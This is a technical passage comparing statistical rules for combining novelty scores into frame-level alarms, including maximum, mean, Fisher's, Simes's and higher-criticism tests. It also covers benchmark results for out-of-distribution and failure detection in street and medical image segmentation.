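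The threshold for the maximum is 3.29. The mean of 20 such scores has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{20}=0.224$, so its threshold is 2.326 times that, or 0.52.

Suppose one object is novel and its score is shifted upward by 4 standard deviations. The score exceeds the threshold of 3.29 unless chance lowers it by more than 0.71, so the maximum detects the object about 76% of the time. The mean rises by only 4/20 = 0.2, which is less than one standard deviation of the mean, so it exceeds its threshold of 0.52 only about 8% of the time.

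Now suppose fog raises all 20 scores by 1. Each score then has a 1.1% chance of exceeding 3.29, so an alarm based on the maximum detects the fog about 20% of the time. The mean also rises by 1, which is 4.5 of its standard deviations, so an alarm based on the mean detects the fog about 98% of the time. The same calculation for other object counts gives the following detection rates.

| Objects | One shifted by 4: maximum | One shifted by 4: mean | All shifted by 1: maximum | All shifted by 1: mean |
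|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 30% | 14% | 46% |
| 20 | 76% | 8% | 20% | 98% |
| 40 | 70% | 5% | 23% | over 99.9% |

Adding known objects to a frame makes a single novel object harder to detect with either the maximum or the mean score, but the maximum is affected far less. When many of the objects are novel, each additional object adds evidence, and averaging the scores makes much better use of it than taking the maximum.

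The mean also needs a threshold that depends on the number of objects, but this threshold falls as the number grows, whereas the maximum's rises. Averages of more scores vary less, so the mean's threshold drops from 1.04 with 5 objects to 0.37 with 40. A fixed threshold of 0.52 would give a false-alarm rate of 12% with 5 objects and 0.05% with 40. With a fixed threshold, false alarms are therefore most common in crowded frames when the system uses the maximum, and in nearly empty frames when it uses the mean.

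### Correlation weakens the mean's advantage

The mean detects fog so well because independent fluctuations largely cancel. Fluctuations that all scores share do not. If each score has variance 1 and each pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the mean is

$$\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}$$

For scores with variance 1 and pairwise correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average never falls below $\rho$, however many objects there are. With $\rho=0.2$ and 20 objects, it is 0.24, compared with 0.05 for 20 independent scores and 0.25 for four. The next table gives the detection rates when all 20 scores rise by 1, with both thresholds reset to keep the false-alarm rate at 1%.

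| Correlation between scores | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 17% |

At a correlation of 0.2, the mean's detection rate would rise only to 46% even with an unlimited number of objects. A low sun that slightly raises every score in an ordinary frame affects the mean in the same way as a light fog, so adding objects does not help distinguish the two. For the single object shifted by 4, the maximum's detection rate is still 76% to 79% at these correlations, while the mean's drops to 2% or 3%.

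Failing to reset the threshold is a worse mistake for the mean than for the maximum. With $\rho=0.2$, using the mean's threshold for independent scores, 0.52, would give a false-alarm rate of 14% instead of 1%. Using the maximum's own threshold for independent scores would give a rate just below 1%.

For score maps the difference is larger still. An obstacle in a Cityscapes frame might cover 2,100 pixels and raise each of their scores by 4 standard deviations. If all pixel scores were independent, the mean over the whole frame would rise by 5.8 of its own standard deviations and detect the obstacle almost every time. But neighbouring pixels tend to have similar scores. If scores varied together in patches the size of the obstacle, the frame would contain only about 1,000 independent scores, one of them novel. The mean would then detect the obstacle 1.4% of the time and the maximum about 40%.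 Assuming that pixels are independent can therefore lead to choosing the wrong rule.

### Fisher's and Simes's tests

Raw scores from different classes or layers may have different scales, but converting them to p-values makes them comparable. The alarm can then test whether all the p-values in a frame could have come from known objects. Statisticians call this a test of the global null hypothesis.

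Fisher's test adds the logarithms:

$$F=-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

If the p-values are independent and nothing is novel, $F$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom. Fisher's test is the counterpart of the sum or mean. For the two-feature Mahalanobis score $s$, $p=e^{-s/2}$, so $-2\ln p=s$ and $F$ is exactly the sum of the scores. The chi-squared distribution also provides what the plain sum lacked, a threshold that depends on the number of objects. For a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 23.2 with 5 objects, 63.7 with 20 and 112.3 with 40.

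Simes's test sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and calculates

$$S=\min_{i}\frac{n\,p_{(i)}}{i}$$

The alarm sounds if $S\le\alpha$. The term for $i=1$ is the Bonferroni correction of the smallest p-value, so Simes's test raises an alarm whenever Bonferroni's does, and sometimes when it doesn't. If the two smallest of 20 p-values are 0.0008 and 0.0009, Bonferroni's correction gives 20 × 0.0008 = 0.016, which is too high for an alarm at the 1% level. The second term of Simes's test is 20 × 0.0009 / 2 = 0.009, so the alarm sounds. Simes's test is similar to using the maximum score, but it is somewhat more sensitive when several objects score high.

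Suppose one of 20 objects has a p-value of 0.0001 and the other 19 are ordinary. The first adds 18.4 to $F$ and the others add 2 each on average, for a total of 56.4. This is below the threshold of 63.7, so $F$ does not trigger the alarm, but $S$ is at most 0.002 and does. If instead all 20 p-values are 0.16, $F$ is 73.3 and triggers the alarm, while $S$ is 0.16 and does not. In line with these examples, *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) recommends Simes's test for rare, strong effects and Fisher's for dense, weak ones.

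Dependence also affects the tests differently. Conformal p-values computed from the same reference scores are positively dependent even if the objects are independent, because an unusually low set of reference scores makes every object look novel. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* explains that Simes's test keeps its false-alarm guarantee in this case, but *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) warns that Fisher's test may not. The maximum and the mean differ in a similar way, since the mean's false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 14% when the scores were correlated.

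*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposes a procedure for deciding which of many hypotheses to reject while limiting the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. The procedure rejects at least one hypothesis exactly when Simes's test rejects, so a system could use it both to raise the alarm and to mark the suspicious objects. When nothing is novel, every rejection is false, so the procedure limits the probability of making any rejection, which is the per-frame false-alarm rate.

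### Higher criticism for a few weak signals

Neither the maximum nor the mean is well suited to a slight rise in a small share of the scores, a case between one strong score and a slight rise in all of them. Donoho and Jin developed higher criticism for this case from a story by the statistician John Tukey. In the story, a young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague explains that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

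Tukey's idea was to test whether the number of significant results is itself surprising. Donoho and Jin do this at every significance level up to some limit $\alpha_0$, often one half, and keep the largest surprise:

$$HC=\max_{1\le i\le\alpha_0 n}\sqrt{n}\;\frac{i/n-p_{(i)}}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\,(1-p_{(i)})}}$$

Here $i/n$ is the share of p-values at or below $p_{(i)}$, and $p_{(i)}$ is the share expected by chance. The denominator scales the difference by how much it varies by chance.

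One published simulation has a million scores, of which 1,000 are shifted by about 2.04. By direct calculation, a test on the maximum score with a 1% false-alarm rate needs a threshold of 5.61 and detects the shift only about 17% of the time. A test on the mean, at the same false-alarm rate, detects it 39% of the time. Counting high scores gives a clearer signal. Above 4.08, twice the shift, chance alone produces about 23 scores and the shifted group adds 21 more. That excess is 4.4 times the standard deviation of the chance count, compared with 3.4 times for scores above 2.04. Higher criticism finds the most informative threshold without needing the size of the shift in advance.

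Donoho and Jin prove that, for large $n$, higher criticism works wherever the ideal test would, even though the ideal test requires knowing the size and number of the shifts. The maximum matches the ideal test only if fewer than about $n^{1/4}$ scores are shifted. Fisher's test fails if fewer than about $\sqrt{n}$ are shifted and no shift exceeds $\sqrt{2\log n}$. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and Simes's test have the same limits as the maximum. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) found the same two boundaries in linear regression, with a sum-of-squares test for dense effects and tests of individual coefficients for very sparse ones.

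For the 2,097,152 pixels of a Cityscapes frame, the boundaries are at 38 and 1,448 shifted pixels. For 20 objects, they are at about two and four shifted objects, which is too few for a theory of large numbers to be much use.

A practical weakness of higher criticism is that the smallest p-value can make $HC$ very large by chance. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, ran simulations with 1,000 to 125,000 scores and found that a 1% false-alarm rate required a threshold of about 10 throughout that range. They often recommend a version that leaves out p-values of $1/n$ or less, which lowers the threshold to about 4.

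Both versions have drawbacks for a street alarm. In the simulation with a million scores, the excess of 4.4 is well below the original version's threshold of 10 but would exceed the modified version's threshold more than half the time. With 20 objects, however, the modified version discards every p-value of 0.05 or less, including a crate's p-value of 0.0001. The original version keeps the crate, but with a threshold of 10 it is no better than the Bonferroni correction for so few objects, because the first term of $HC$ is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,p_{(1)}}$, which exceeds 10 only if $n\,p_{(1)}$ is below 0.01.

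Unlike the patch maximum, neither version uses the positions of the scores. Higher criticism gives the same value whether 500 pixels with slightly raised scores form one object or lie scattered across the frame.

### Maximum, Simes and Fisher inside one network

*A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) combines three of these rules to decide whether a single image is novel. Its method, MaSF (Max-Simes-Fisher), pools the values inside an image classifier. Each of the classifier's many layers produces a set of channels, which are grids of numbers that respond to different image features.

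MaSF takes the maximum of each channel's grid and compares it with the maxima from training images of the same class to get a p-value. Both unusually high and unusually low values count as evidence of novelty. Simes's test combines the p-values of all channels in a layer, and Fisher's test then combines the layers. A final comparison with separate validation images turns the result into a p-value for the whole image.

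This last step provides the guarantee. The validation images pass through the same correlated layers as the test image, so their results show how the combined statistic varies. Fisher's usual chi-squared distribution would be wrong here because the layers are correlated. The validation images of each class must be independent draws from one distribution, and independent of the training images and the test image.

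Since the true class of a test image is unknown, MaSF can calculate a p-value for every class and raise the alarm only if all of them are at most $\alpha$. The false-alarm probability is then at most $\alpha$. Using only the predicted class is simpler, but the bound becomes the network's error rate plus $\alpha$ times its accuracy. For a network with 95% accuracy and $\alpha=1\%$, that is almost 6%.

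Haroush and colleagues also tested other combinations. The table shows the average percentage of novel images detected at a 5% false-alarm rate. It covers two older network types and several collections of small images, such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN's photographs of house numbers.

| Rule across layers | Rule across channels | Maximum within channels | Mean within channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | Simes | 96.4 | 91.1 |
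| Fisher | Fisher | 95.3 | 89.8 |
| Simes | Simes | 95.3 | 87.9 |
| Simes | Fisher | 90.1 | 80.1 |

These scores are now of historical interest, but the comparison within each row is still useful. The maximum scored 5 to 10 points higher than the mean, whatever the other two rules were. However, the images mostly show a single subject, so the result is weak evidence for a frame with 40 objects. The rules also pooled network features, whereas a frame alarm pools finished novelty scores.

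The advantage of Fisher's test across layers suggests that signs of novelty are spread through the network. Haroush and colleagues offer two explanations for the success of Simes's test across channels: only a few channels may show the novelty, or the channels may be strongly correlated. The second seems more likely, because in a further experiment MaSF still detected 95.2% of the novel images using a random 10% of the channels. That would be surprising if only a few channels carried the evidence. Haroush and colleagues also found that the layers were more strongly correlated in DenseNet, one of the two network types, and blamed this for MaSF's weaker results there. Correlation makes Fisher's sum vary more from image to image, as it does the mean.

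### Guarantees from limited calibration data

Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use two Gaussian scores to explain why adding scores can fail. If novelty raises one score by 1 and lowers the other by 1, their sum does not change, so testing the scores separately works better. If novelty raises both by 1, testing the sum works better.

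Their own method applies a stricter version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to several novelty scores of the same image. For $K$ scores, it divides all significance levels by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1K$, which keeps the guarantee valid however the scores depend on each other, and by a further factor to account for the limited size of the calibration set. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and a 10% false-alarm rate, combining 11 scores from one network detected 97.0% to 98.0% of the images in four novel collections, compared with 82.8% to 91.0% for a single Mahalanobis score. The comparison changes both the scores and the rule, so part of this gain must come from having more scores.

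Protecting against any dependence would make a single novel object in a frame harder to detect. For 20 scores the first divisor is 3.6, so the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.014% instead of Bonferroni's 0.05%. In the Gaussian example, the detection rate for an object shifted by 4 would fall from 76% to 64%, even without the second margin. Bonferroni's correction is also valid under any dependence, so it is the better choice for this purpose.

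*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) compares several rules more directly by giving them the same 24 scores per image, again with CIFAR-10 as the known data. At a 5% false-alarm rate, Fisher's test detected 86.2% of images from other collections on average, Simes's 80.1% and Bonferroni's 79.2%. Stouffer's test, which is the mean of Gaussian scores up to a constant factor, reached 86.3%. Theory predicts this advantage for Fisher's and Stouffer's tests if an unfamiliar image raises most of its 24 scores. When the novel images came instead from a tenth CIFAR-10 class that the network had not seen in training, Simes's test detected 74.3% at a 25% false-alarm rate, Stouffer's 73.7%, and Fisher's and Bonferroni's 73.3% each, differences too small to favor any of the tests.

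Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, use Fisher's test to combine two novelty statistics from a generative model. They also consider the harmonic mean of the p-values, which usually works better when the statistics are dependent. The harmonic mean gives the smallest p-values the most weight, so it behaves more like taking the maximum novelty score.

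Reehorst and Schniter also address how many calibration examples a guarantee requires, and their answer applies equally to whole frames. Suppose an alarm sounds only if a frame's score exceeds those of all calibration frames. With 99 ordinary calibration frames, the false-alarm rate is 1% on average over all possible calibration sets, but a particular set may produce a higher rate. Their method requires 230 frames for 90% confidence that the rate is at most 1%. This calculation needs no assumption about how the scores within a frame depend on each other, but the frames must be independent. Successive video frames show mostly the same objects, so 230 frames from a few seconds of driving would not be enough. For the same reason, a per-frame rate does not translate directly into alarms per hour.

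### Scores that are neither independent nor identically distributed

The formulas for $n$ objects assume that all known objects are equally likely to score high. In traffic, a distant, half-hidden pedestrian may be far more likely to do so than a nearby car. Suppose that 5% of known objects are difficult and exceed the threshold 1% of the time, while the rest never exceed it. The average error per object is then 0.05%, the level calculated for 20 objects. But a frame with 20 difficult pedestrians would cause a false alarm 18% of the time, and a frame with 20 easy cars would never cause one. Correcting for the object count cannot fix this, because both frames have the same count.

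Comparing each object with similar reference objects, as Lee, Park and Kang do for box size, reduces the problem, but their guarantee still treats the boxes of one image as independent. Conformal methods generally assume that scores are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) requires the calibration scores and the scores of all known test objects to be jointly exchangeable. The scores of twenty pedestrians in one rainy frame violate this condition if the calibration scores come from many different frames, because the rain affects all twenty together.

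Calibrating on whole frames avoids this problem, but it controls only the average false-alarm rate over the mix of frames used. An overall rate of 1% can mean 20% in the busiest 5% of frames and zero in the rest. A system can calibrate busy frames separately, but each group then needs its own 230 independent frames.

Calibration on ordinary frames cannot show how high a novel object will score. The shift of 4 in the Gaussian example is an assumption. With a shift of 2, the maximum's detection rate for one novel object among 20 would fall from 76% to about 11%. Haroush and colleagues note that no test is the most powerful against every kind of novelty, so choosing between the maximum and the mean requires some knowledge of which scores novel objects raise, and by how much.

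## Benchmark comparisons on segmentation score maps

Benchmarks can show which scores rise on unfamiliar images in practice. *Better than Average* has the most detailed results for segmentation networks, comparing 16 pooling rules on the same score maps in ten settings.

### Sixteen pooling rules in ten settings

Each setting compares ordinary images, similar to the network's training images, with novel ones. In the street setting, the network is trained on frames from the video game GTA V, and the novel images are real Cityscapes frames. Two settings use computer-generated colon tissue, and their novel images contain extra red blood cells or paler cell nuclei. Two more use real colon tissue, and their novel images come from a medical centre that contributed no training images. The network sorts cells by type in one and separates individual cells in the other. The lung-nodule settings train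 on benign nodules and test on malignant ones, or train on textured nodules and test on untextured ones. Of the remaining three, two train on images of the worm *C. elegans* and test on other nematodes or on protists, and one trains on drone photographs of maize fields and tests on hand-held ones that show more weed species.

The pixel scores come from Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout continues this afterwards, so repeated passes of one image give slightly different outputs. The benchmark passes each image through the network ten times, averages the class probabilities at each pixel and calculates a normalised entropy:

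$$u_i=-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\bar p_i(c)\,\log \bar p_i(c)$$

Here $\bar p_i(c)$ is the average probability of class $c$ at pixel $i$, and $K$ is the number of classes. The score is 0 if a single class has all the probability and 1 if all classes are equally likely.

The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over 500 bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the test images with replacement. The patch maximum uses a 10-by-10-pixel window, and the above-threshold average uses a threshold of 0.5. The last column gives results for a learned combination of many pooling rules.

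| Novel images | Mean | Top 10% | Patch maximum | Above threshold | Class-balanced mean | Area-weighted mean | Learned combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra blood cells | 50 | 54 | 52 | 66 | 72 | 60 | 84 |
| Paler nuclei | 64 | 69 | 64 | 78 | 79 | 83 | 87 |
| Real streets | 74 | 46 | 44 | 32 | 89 | 84 | 100 |
| Malignant nodules | 95 | 96 | 91 | 47 | 57 | 57 | 86 |
| Untextured nodules | 50 | 50 | 59 | 45 | 82 | 82 | 77 |
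| New medical centre, single cells | 77 | 75 | 65 | 61 | 68 | 71 | 45 |
| New medical centre, cell types | 79 | 77 | 65 | 59 | 68 | 59 | 44 |
| Hand-held crop photographs | 33 | 32 | 49 | 43 | 58 | 57 | 95 |
| Other nematodes | 48 | 43 | 69 | 54 | 77 | 77 | 100 |
| Protists | 56 | 54 | 86 | 63 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| Mean rank among 16 rules | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.1 | 11.1 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.2 |

The mean performs poorly in six of the ten settings. Its AUROC is between 48% and 64% in five of them. In the sixth, the crop photographs, it is 33%, so ordinary images usually score higher than novel ones.

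Even the mean's best result, 95% for malignant nodules, is less impressive than it looks because malignant nodules are usually larger than benign ones. All the scans are crops of the same size, so a larger nodule raises the mean even if the network is no less certain about each pixel. The two class averages, which divide by the nodule's area, reach only 57%.

The three above-threshold averages have the worst mean ranks, from 11.1 to 12.0. The learned combination beats every individual rule in six settings, but it does so poorly on real tissue that its mean rank only equals that of the class-balanced mean.

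*Better than Average* compares the rules with one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank tests on paired results. The class-balanced mean, the area-weighted mean and the learned combinations significantly outperform the other rules at the 5% level. However, the tests use bootstrapped AUROCs, so drawing more bootstrap samples lowers the p-values without adding any images. In the four settings with only 25 ordinary test images, the standard deviation across bootstrap samples reaches 8 percentage points. The ranking is therefore less certain than the p-values make it look, especially for a new kind of image.

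The setting with extra blood cells is the most similar of the ten to a small unfamiliar object in a crowded street, because each new cell is small and the image is already full of known ones. The mean does no better than chance, as theory predicts for sparse novelty, but the patch maximum and the top 10% are hardly better than the mean. The supplement attributes this to the borders of ordinary cells, which already have high uncertainty. These borders have the same effect as the clusters of ordinary high scores in the invented frame B.

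Other pixel scores change this result considerably. The top 10% rule reaches 72% when the uncertainty comes from the class probabilities of a single pass, and 86% when it comes from an ensemble of several versions of the network. A patch maximum with a window of 20 by 20 pixels improves from 47% to 66% with the single pass and 78% with the ensemble, while the mean rises from 50% to 62% with either. *Better than Average* concludes that the ranking of the rules is largely stable across uncertainty methods, which is true of the averages over all settings but not of this setting.

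### How the learned combination works

The learned combination describes each image by the results of 16 rules and learns which descriptions are normal. Thirteen of these results are pooled scores: the mean, three top-k means, three patch maxima, three above-threshold averages, the class-balanced and area-weighted means, and the top-k mean with $k$ equal to the foreground area.

The other three inputs measure how the scores are arranged. Each gives pixel $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, based on the 3 by 3 pixels around it:

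- The clustering weight is Moran's I, a statistic that is near 1 if neighbouring pixels have similar scores and near 0 if the scores look like random noise. Negative values count as 0.
- The edge weight, or edge density, is the share of pixels in the window where the score changes steeply.
- The local-entropy weight sorts the scores into four ranges. It is 0 if the whole window falls into one range and high if the scores vary widely.

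The measure for the whole image is the share of the total uncertainty that lies in highly weighted pixels:

$$R=\frac{\sum_i u_i\,w_i}{\sum_i u_i}$$

Suppose 70% of an image's uncertainty lies on sharp edges, where pixels have an edge weight of 0.8, and the rest lies on pixels with a weight of 0.1. Then $R$ is 0.59. If only 30% lies on sharp edges, $R$ falls to 0.31, even if the mean score is unchanged.

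To fit the combination, *Better than Average* takes ordinary images that are not in the test set and calculates the 16 values for each. It standardises every value by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Then it fits a Gaussian mixture, a probability density with several bell-shaped components, to the resulting vectors $f$:

$$p(f)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\pi_m\,\mathcal N(f\mid\mu_m,\Sigma_m)$$

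Component $m$ has a weight $\pi_m$, a mean $\mu_m$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_m$. The number of components $M$ is chosen with the Bayesian information criterion, which balances the fit against the number of parameters. The score of a new image is its negative log-likelihood, $-\ln p(f)$.

If the mixture has only one component, the combination ranks images exactly as a Mahalanobis score would if it were computed on pooled values instead of network features. With more components, the mixture can represent separate groups of ordinary images, such as quiet and busy streets.

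A density model can detect unusually low values as well as high ones, and values that are normal individually but rarely occur together. Leaving out any one of the 16 inputs usually changes the result very little. Compressing the inputs to fewer dimensions before fitting can make detection worse, because novel images may differ in a direction in which ordinary images hardly vary.

*Better than Average* also tests gradual changes in the computer-generated tissue. The combined score rises in 94% of comparisons as the nuclei become paler and in 84% as blood cells are added. The mean rises almost every time but separates changed from unchanged images less clearly.

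The combination fails on real tissue from the new medical centre, with AUROCs of 45% and 44%, while the mean reaches 77% and 79%. According to the supplement, tissue folds, background noise and varying cell positions produce both high and low values in ordinary and novel images. The new centre's images mainly have higher uncertainty overall, which the mean measures directly. The density model also scores unusually low values as novel, so it responds to variation unrelated to the new centre.

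Another weakness is that the combination needs a lot of data to fit. With 16 inputs, each full covariance matrix has 136 distinct entries. The worm collection has only 100 images, and 25 are in the test set, so at most 75 remain for the fit. The combination still scores 100% there, probably because the novel organisms look so different that even a rough model detects them. A driving system would need many more ordinary frames to detect subtler changes.

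### From video-game streets to Cityscapes

The street setting has 300 ordinary GTA frames and 300 novel Cityscapes frames, and the network distinguishes 19 classes. The next table gives the AUROC in percent for three kinds of pixel uncertainty. The ensemble consists of five separately trained networks.

| Rule | Dropout | Single pass | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 74 | 74 | 78 |
| Top 40% | 64 | 60 | 67 |
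| Top 25% | 60 | 56 | 60 |
| Top 10% | 46 | 44 | 42 |
| Patch maximum, 50 by 50 | 46 | 42 | 44 |
| Patch maximum, 10 by 10 | 44 | 35 | 38 |
| Above-threshold average, 0.5 | 32 | 31 | 25 |
| Area-weighted mean | 84 | 80 | 89 |
| Class-balanced mean | 89 | 90 | 93 |
| Combination of 13 pooled scores | 73 | 80 | 79 |
| Combination of 3 spatial measures | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Combination of all 16 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

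The top-k mean improves steadily as it averages more of the frame, and the mean over all pixels is better still. This fits the theory of dense novelty, because the change from game graphics to real images affects the whole frame.

The theory does not explain why the patch maximum falls below 50%. The reason is probably that the ordinary GTA frames have high uncertainty in a few places, especially around unlabelled or rare classes such as the bonnet of the camera's own vehicle. The patch maximum is determined by these places, so it ranks the GTA frames above the Cityscapes frames, where uncertainty is more diffuse. The bonnet always fills the same part of the image, so a driving system could mask it out, and the patch maximum might then do better.

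The above-threshold average has an additional problem with 19 classes. A pixel for which two classes are equally likely scores only $\ln 2/\ln 19=0.24$. A pixel scores above 0.5 only if the network is as uncertain as if more than four classes were equally likely. An ordinary boundary between a road and a pavement would therefore seldom count towards the average, even though more diffuse boundaries are what distinguish the Cityscapes frames.

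Edge density separates the two sources best. The Cityscapes maps are blurrier and have less of their uncertainty along sharp edges, so their edge density is lower than in the GTA frames. The Gaussian mixture can handle this because it scores a value by how common it is among ordinary frames, whereas a rule that treated high values as novel would rank the two sources in the wrong order. With dropout or the ensemble, the combination without the spatial measures does about as well as the plain mean.

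These results provide very little evidence about detecting one small object. Every Cityscapes frame differs entirely in appearance from the game graphics, and no test frame shows an otherwise familiar scene with one novel object. An obstacle of average size in SegmentMeIfYouCan covers 0.10% of the image, so it could raise the frame mean by at most 0.001, even if every one of its pixels had the maximum score of 1.

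The edge measure would hardly change either. If an ordinary frame has a mean uncertainty of 0.05 and the obstacle's pixels score 0.5, the obstacle contributes about 1% of the total uncertainty and can change $R$ by at most about one percentage point. The AUROC of 100% therefore applies to a change of image source and would not carry over to lost cargo.

The tested top-k means are also too coarse for such an object, because even the smallest averages 10% of the frame, about 100 times the area of the average obstacle. The 10 by 10 window is small enough, but the benchmark doesn't include the plain maximum.

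### Class weights and area weights

The area-weighted mean is the plain mean computed without the background pixels. Its better mean rank, 5.9 compared with 9.8 for the plain mean, therefore comes from leaving out the background and not from weighting by area.

Comparing the area-weighted mean with the class-balanced mean shows the effect of the weights more clearly, because both leave out the same background. The nodule and worm settings have only one foreground class, so the two rules give identical results there. The class-balanced mean is better in four of the other six settings, including the two with the largest differences: 12 percentage points for extra blood cells and 9 for cell types from the new medical centre. The area-weighted mean is better by 3 or 4 points in the two settings where the network separates individual cells.

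For a driving alarm, the choice of background could matter more than the weights. Excluding the sky would remove pixels that are irrelevant to most obstacles, but excluding the road would be dangerous. A network may label a crate as road, as in the example from Angus and colleagues, and the crate's scores would then be excluded too.

Medical segmentation has a related problem. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), a study of CT and MRI scans, averages uncertainty within each anatomical structure the network has marked. If the network misses a structure entirely, there is no region to average over, so the study excludes such cases from its detection scores and reports them separately as undetectable. Any rule based on predicted classes likewise depends on the segmentation it is supposed to check.

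### Predicting segmentation errors

A frame alarm can also aim to detect images that the network segments badly, whether or not they are novel. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, point out that this task differs from detecting novelty. All scans from a new hospital may be novel, but the network will segment only some badly, and it can also fail on familiar scans.

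The usual measure of segmentation quality is the Dice score. For a predicted region $A$ and a correct region $B$, it is $2|A\cap B|/(|A|+|B|)$, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The risk of an image is 1 minus its Dice score. A risk-coverage curve plots the average risk of the images that remain after the system rejects those with the highest frame scores, so a smaller area under the curve is better.

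Zenk and colleagues explain why they prefer this measure to a simple rank correlation using four images with risks of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72. Swapping the first two in the ranking changes the rank correlation as much as swapping the last two. But when the system keeps only the image with the highest confidence, the first swap raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.5. The second swap changes the risk only when the system keeps three images, and it raises their average risk from 0.433 to 0.44.

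*Better than Average* uses the excess area, which is the area minus what a perfect ranking would give. The table compares the two tasks, with ranks averaged over all ten settings. Lower values are better in every column.

| Rule | Rank, novel images | Rank, segmentation errors | Excess area, streets | Excess area, crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k mean, $k$ = foreground area | 6.6 | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
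| Learned combination | 5.2 | 4.2 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Class-balanced mean | 5.2 | 6.7 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Above-threshold average, 0.5 | 11.1 | 8.1 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Patch maximum, 10 by 10 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Area-weighted mean | 5.9 | 10.7 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Mean | 9.8 | 11.9 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

The area-weighted mean drops from third to thirteenth among the 16 rules. According to *Better than Average*, segmentation errors often occur in small objects, which have little influence on an average dominated by large ones. The class-balanced mean predicts errors better than the area-weighted mean in all six settings where the two can differ.

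Part of this advantage may come from how the benchmark measures errors. In the settings with several semantic classes, it uses a Dice score that reflects performance class by class, so mistakes in a small class count heavily. A rule with equal class weights suits such a measure. But the class-balanced mean also leads slightly in the two single-cell settings, where the Dice score pools all the objects, so the measure can't fully explain the advantage.

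The above-threshold average does better here than at detecting novel images, because many errors lie along object boundaries, where uncertainty is also highest. On real tissue, the learned combination does well despite its earlier failure, with an excess area for single cells of 0.16, compared with 0.32 for the mean. The images it scores as unusual are often badly segmented, but they don't come disproportionately from the new medical centre. For an alarm meant to prevent bad decisions, detecting bad segmentations may be more useful than detecting images from a new centre.

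Zenk and colleagues tested failure detection on five public collections of three-dimensional medical scans, with realistic changes between training and test data. They criticise earlier comparisons for using only simple pooling such as the mean, which is biased by object size. The most reliable method in their benchmark trains several networks, calculates the Dice score between each pair of predicted segmentations and treats low agreement as a warning, without pooling pixel scores.

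This pairwise Dice score is more sensitive to small objects than the mean because the rest of the image doesn't dilute it. If one network marks 1,600 pixels as an object and another marks only 800 of them, their Dice score for that class is 0.67, whatever the image size. But the method depends on the networks disagreeing, so if they all label a crate as road, the crate causes no warning.

### Agreement between the benchmarks

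Kahl and colleagues had already compared pooling rules on the nodule and street data, together with five ways of producing predictions and several pixel scores. The best pooling rule for detecting novel images depended heavily on the dataset. On malignant nodules, the differences between rules were larger than the standard deviations caused by changing the other components. They recommend testing several rules on each new dataset, which requires no retraining.

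They also used the frame scores for active learning, which selects unlabelled images for people to annotate. The patch maximum worked better than the above-threshold average on nodules, while the sum over the whole image worked best on streets. *Better than Average* found the same order when detecting novel images, with the patch maximum ahead on nodules but behind the whole-frame mean on streets. These results are not fully independent, because both studies use the same two data sources and share some authors.

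In their street data, Kahl and colleagues randomly reassigned a third of the labels for five classes, including cars and people, to a duplicate of each class, so the network could not predict which label was correct. This made large areas uncertain even in familiar frames. Whole-frame sums may include much of this uncertainty unless the pixel score filters it out.

One such score, mutual information, is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If ten passes all give two classes a probability of 50% each, the entropy is high but the mutual information is zero. If five passes are certain of one class and five of the other, the mutual information is high. Kahl and colleagues found that scores of this type consistently detected novel images better than average, and their advantage was larger when the ordinary data were more ambiguous.

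*U-SEG* (2026), a broader comparison of uncertainty methods for segmentation, also found mutual information clearly best for detecting novel images. But it concludes that pooling over the whole image is the best overall choice, which conflicts with *Better than Average*. The two papers used different combinations of datasets, tasks and pixel scores. *Better than Average* uses the entropy of the averaged predictions, which is also high where familiar objects are ambiguous, so some of the mean's poor results may be due to the pixel score.

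### Output uncertainty and Mahalanobis scores

All these score maps measure uncertainty in the network's output, whereas a Mahalanobis score measures distance in its features. If the network confidently assigns a novel object to a known class, the output uncertainty is low and no pooling rule can recover the object, but the object's features may still be far from every class mean. Conversely, a boundary between two familiar classes far from the camera can have high entropy even though its features are common in the training data.

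Earlier comparisons of the two kinds of score can also mislead. Kahl and colleagues criticise a 2021 study by Gonzalez and colleagues on lung lesions in Covid-19 patients for pooling all the competing uncertainty scores with a simple mean. The study's own score, a Mahalanobis distance, needed no pooling of pixel scores, so its advantage may have come partly from the poor pooling rule used for its competitors.

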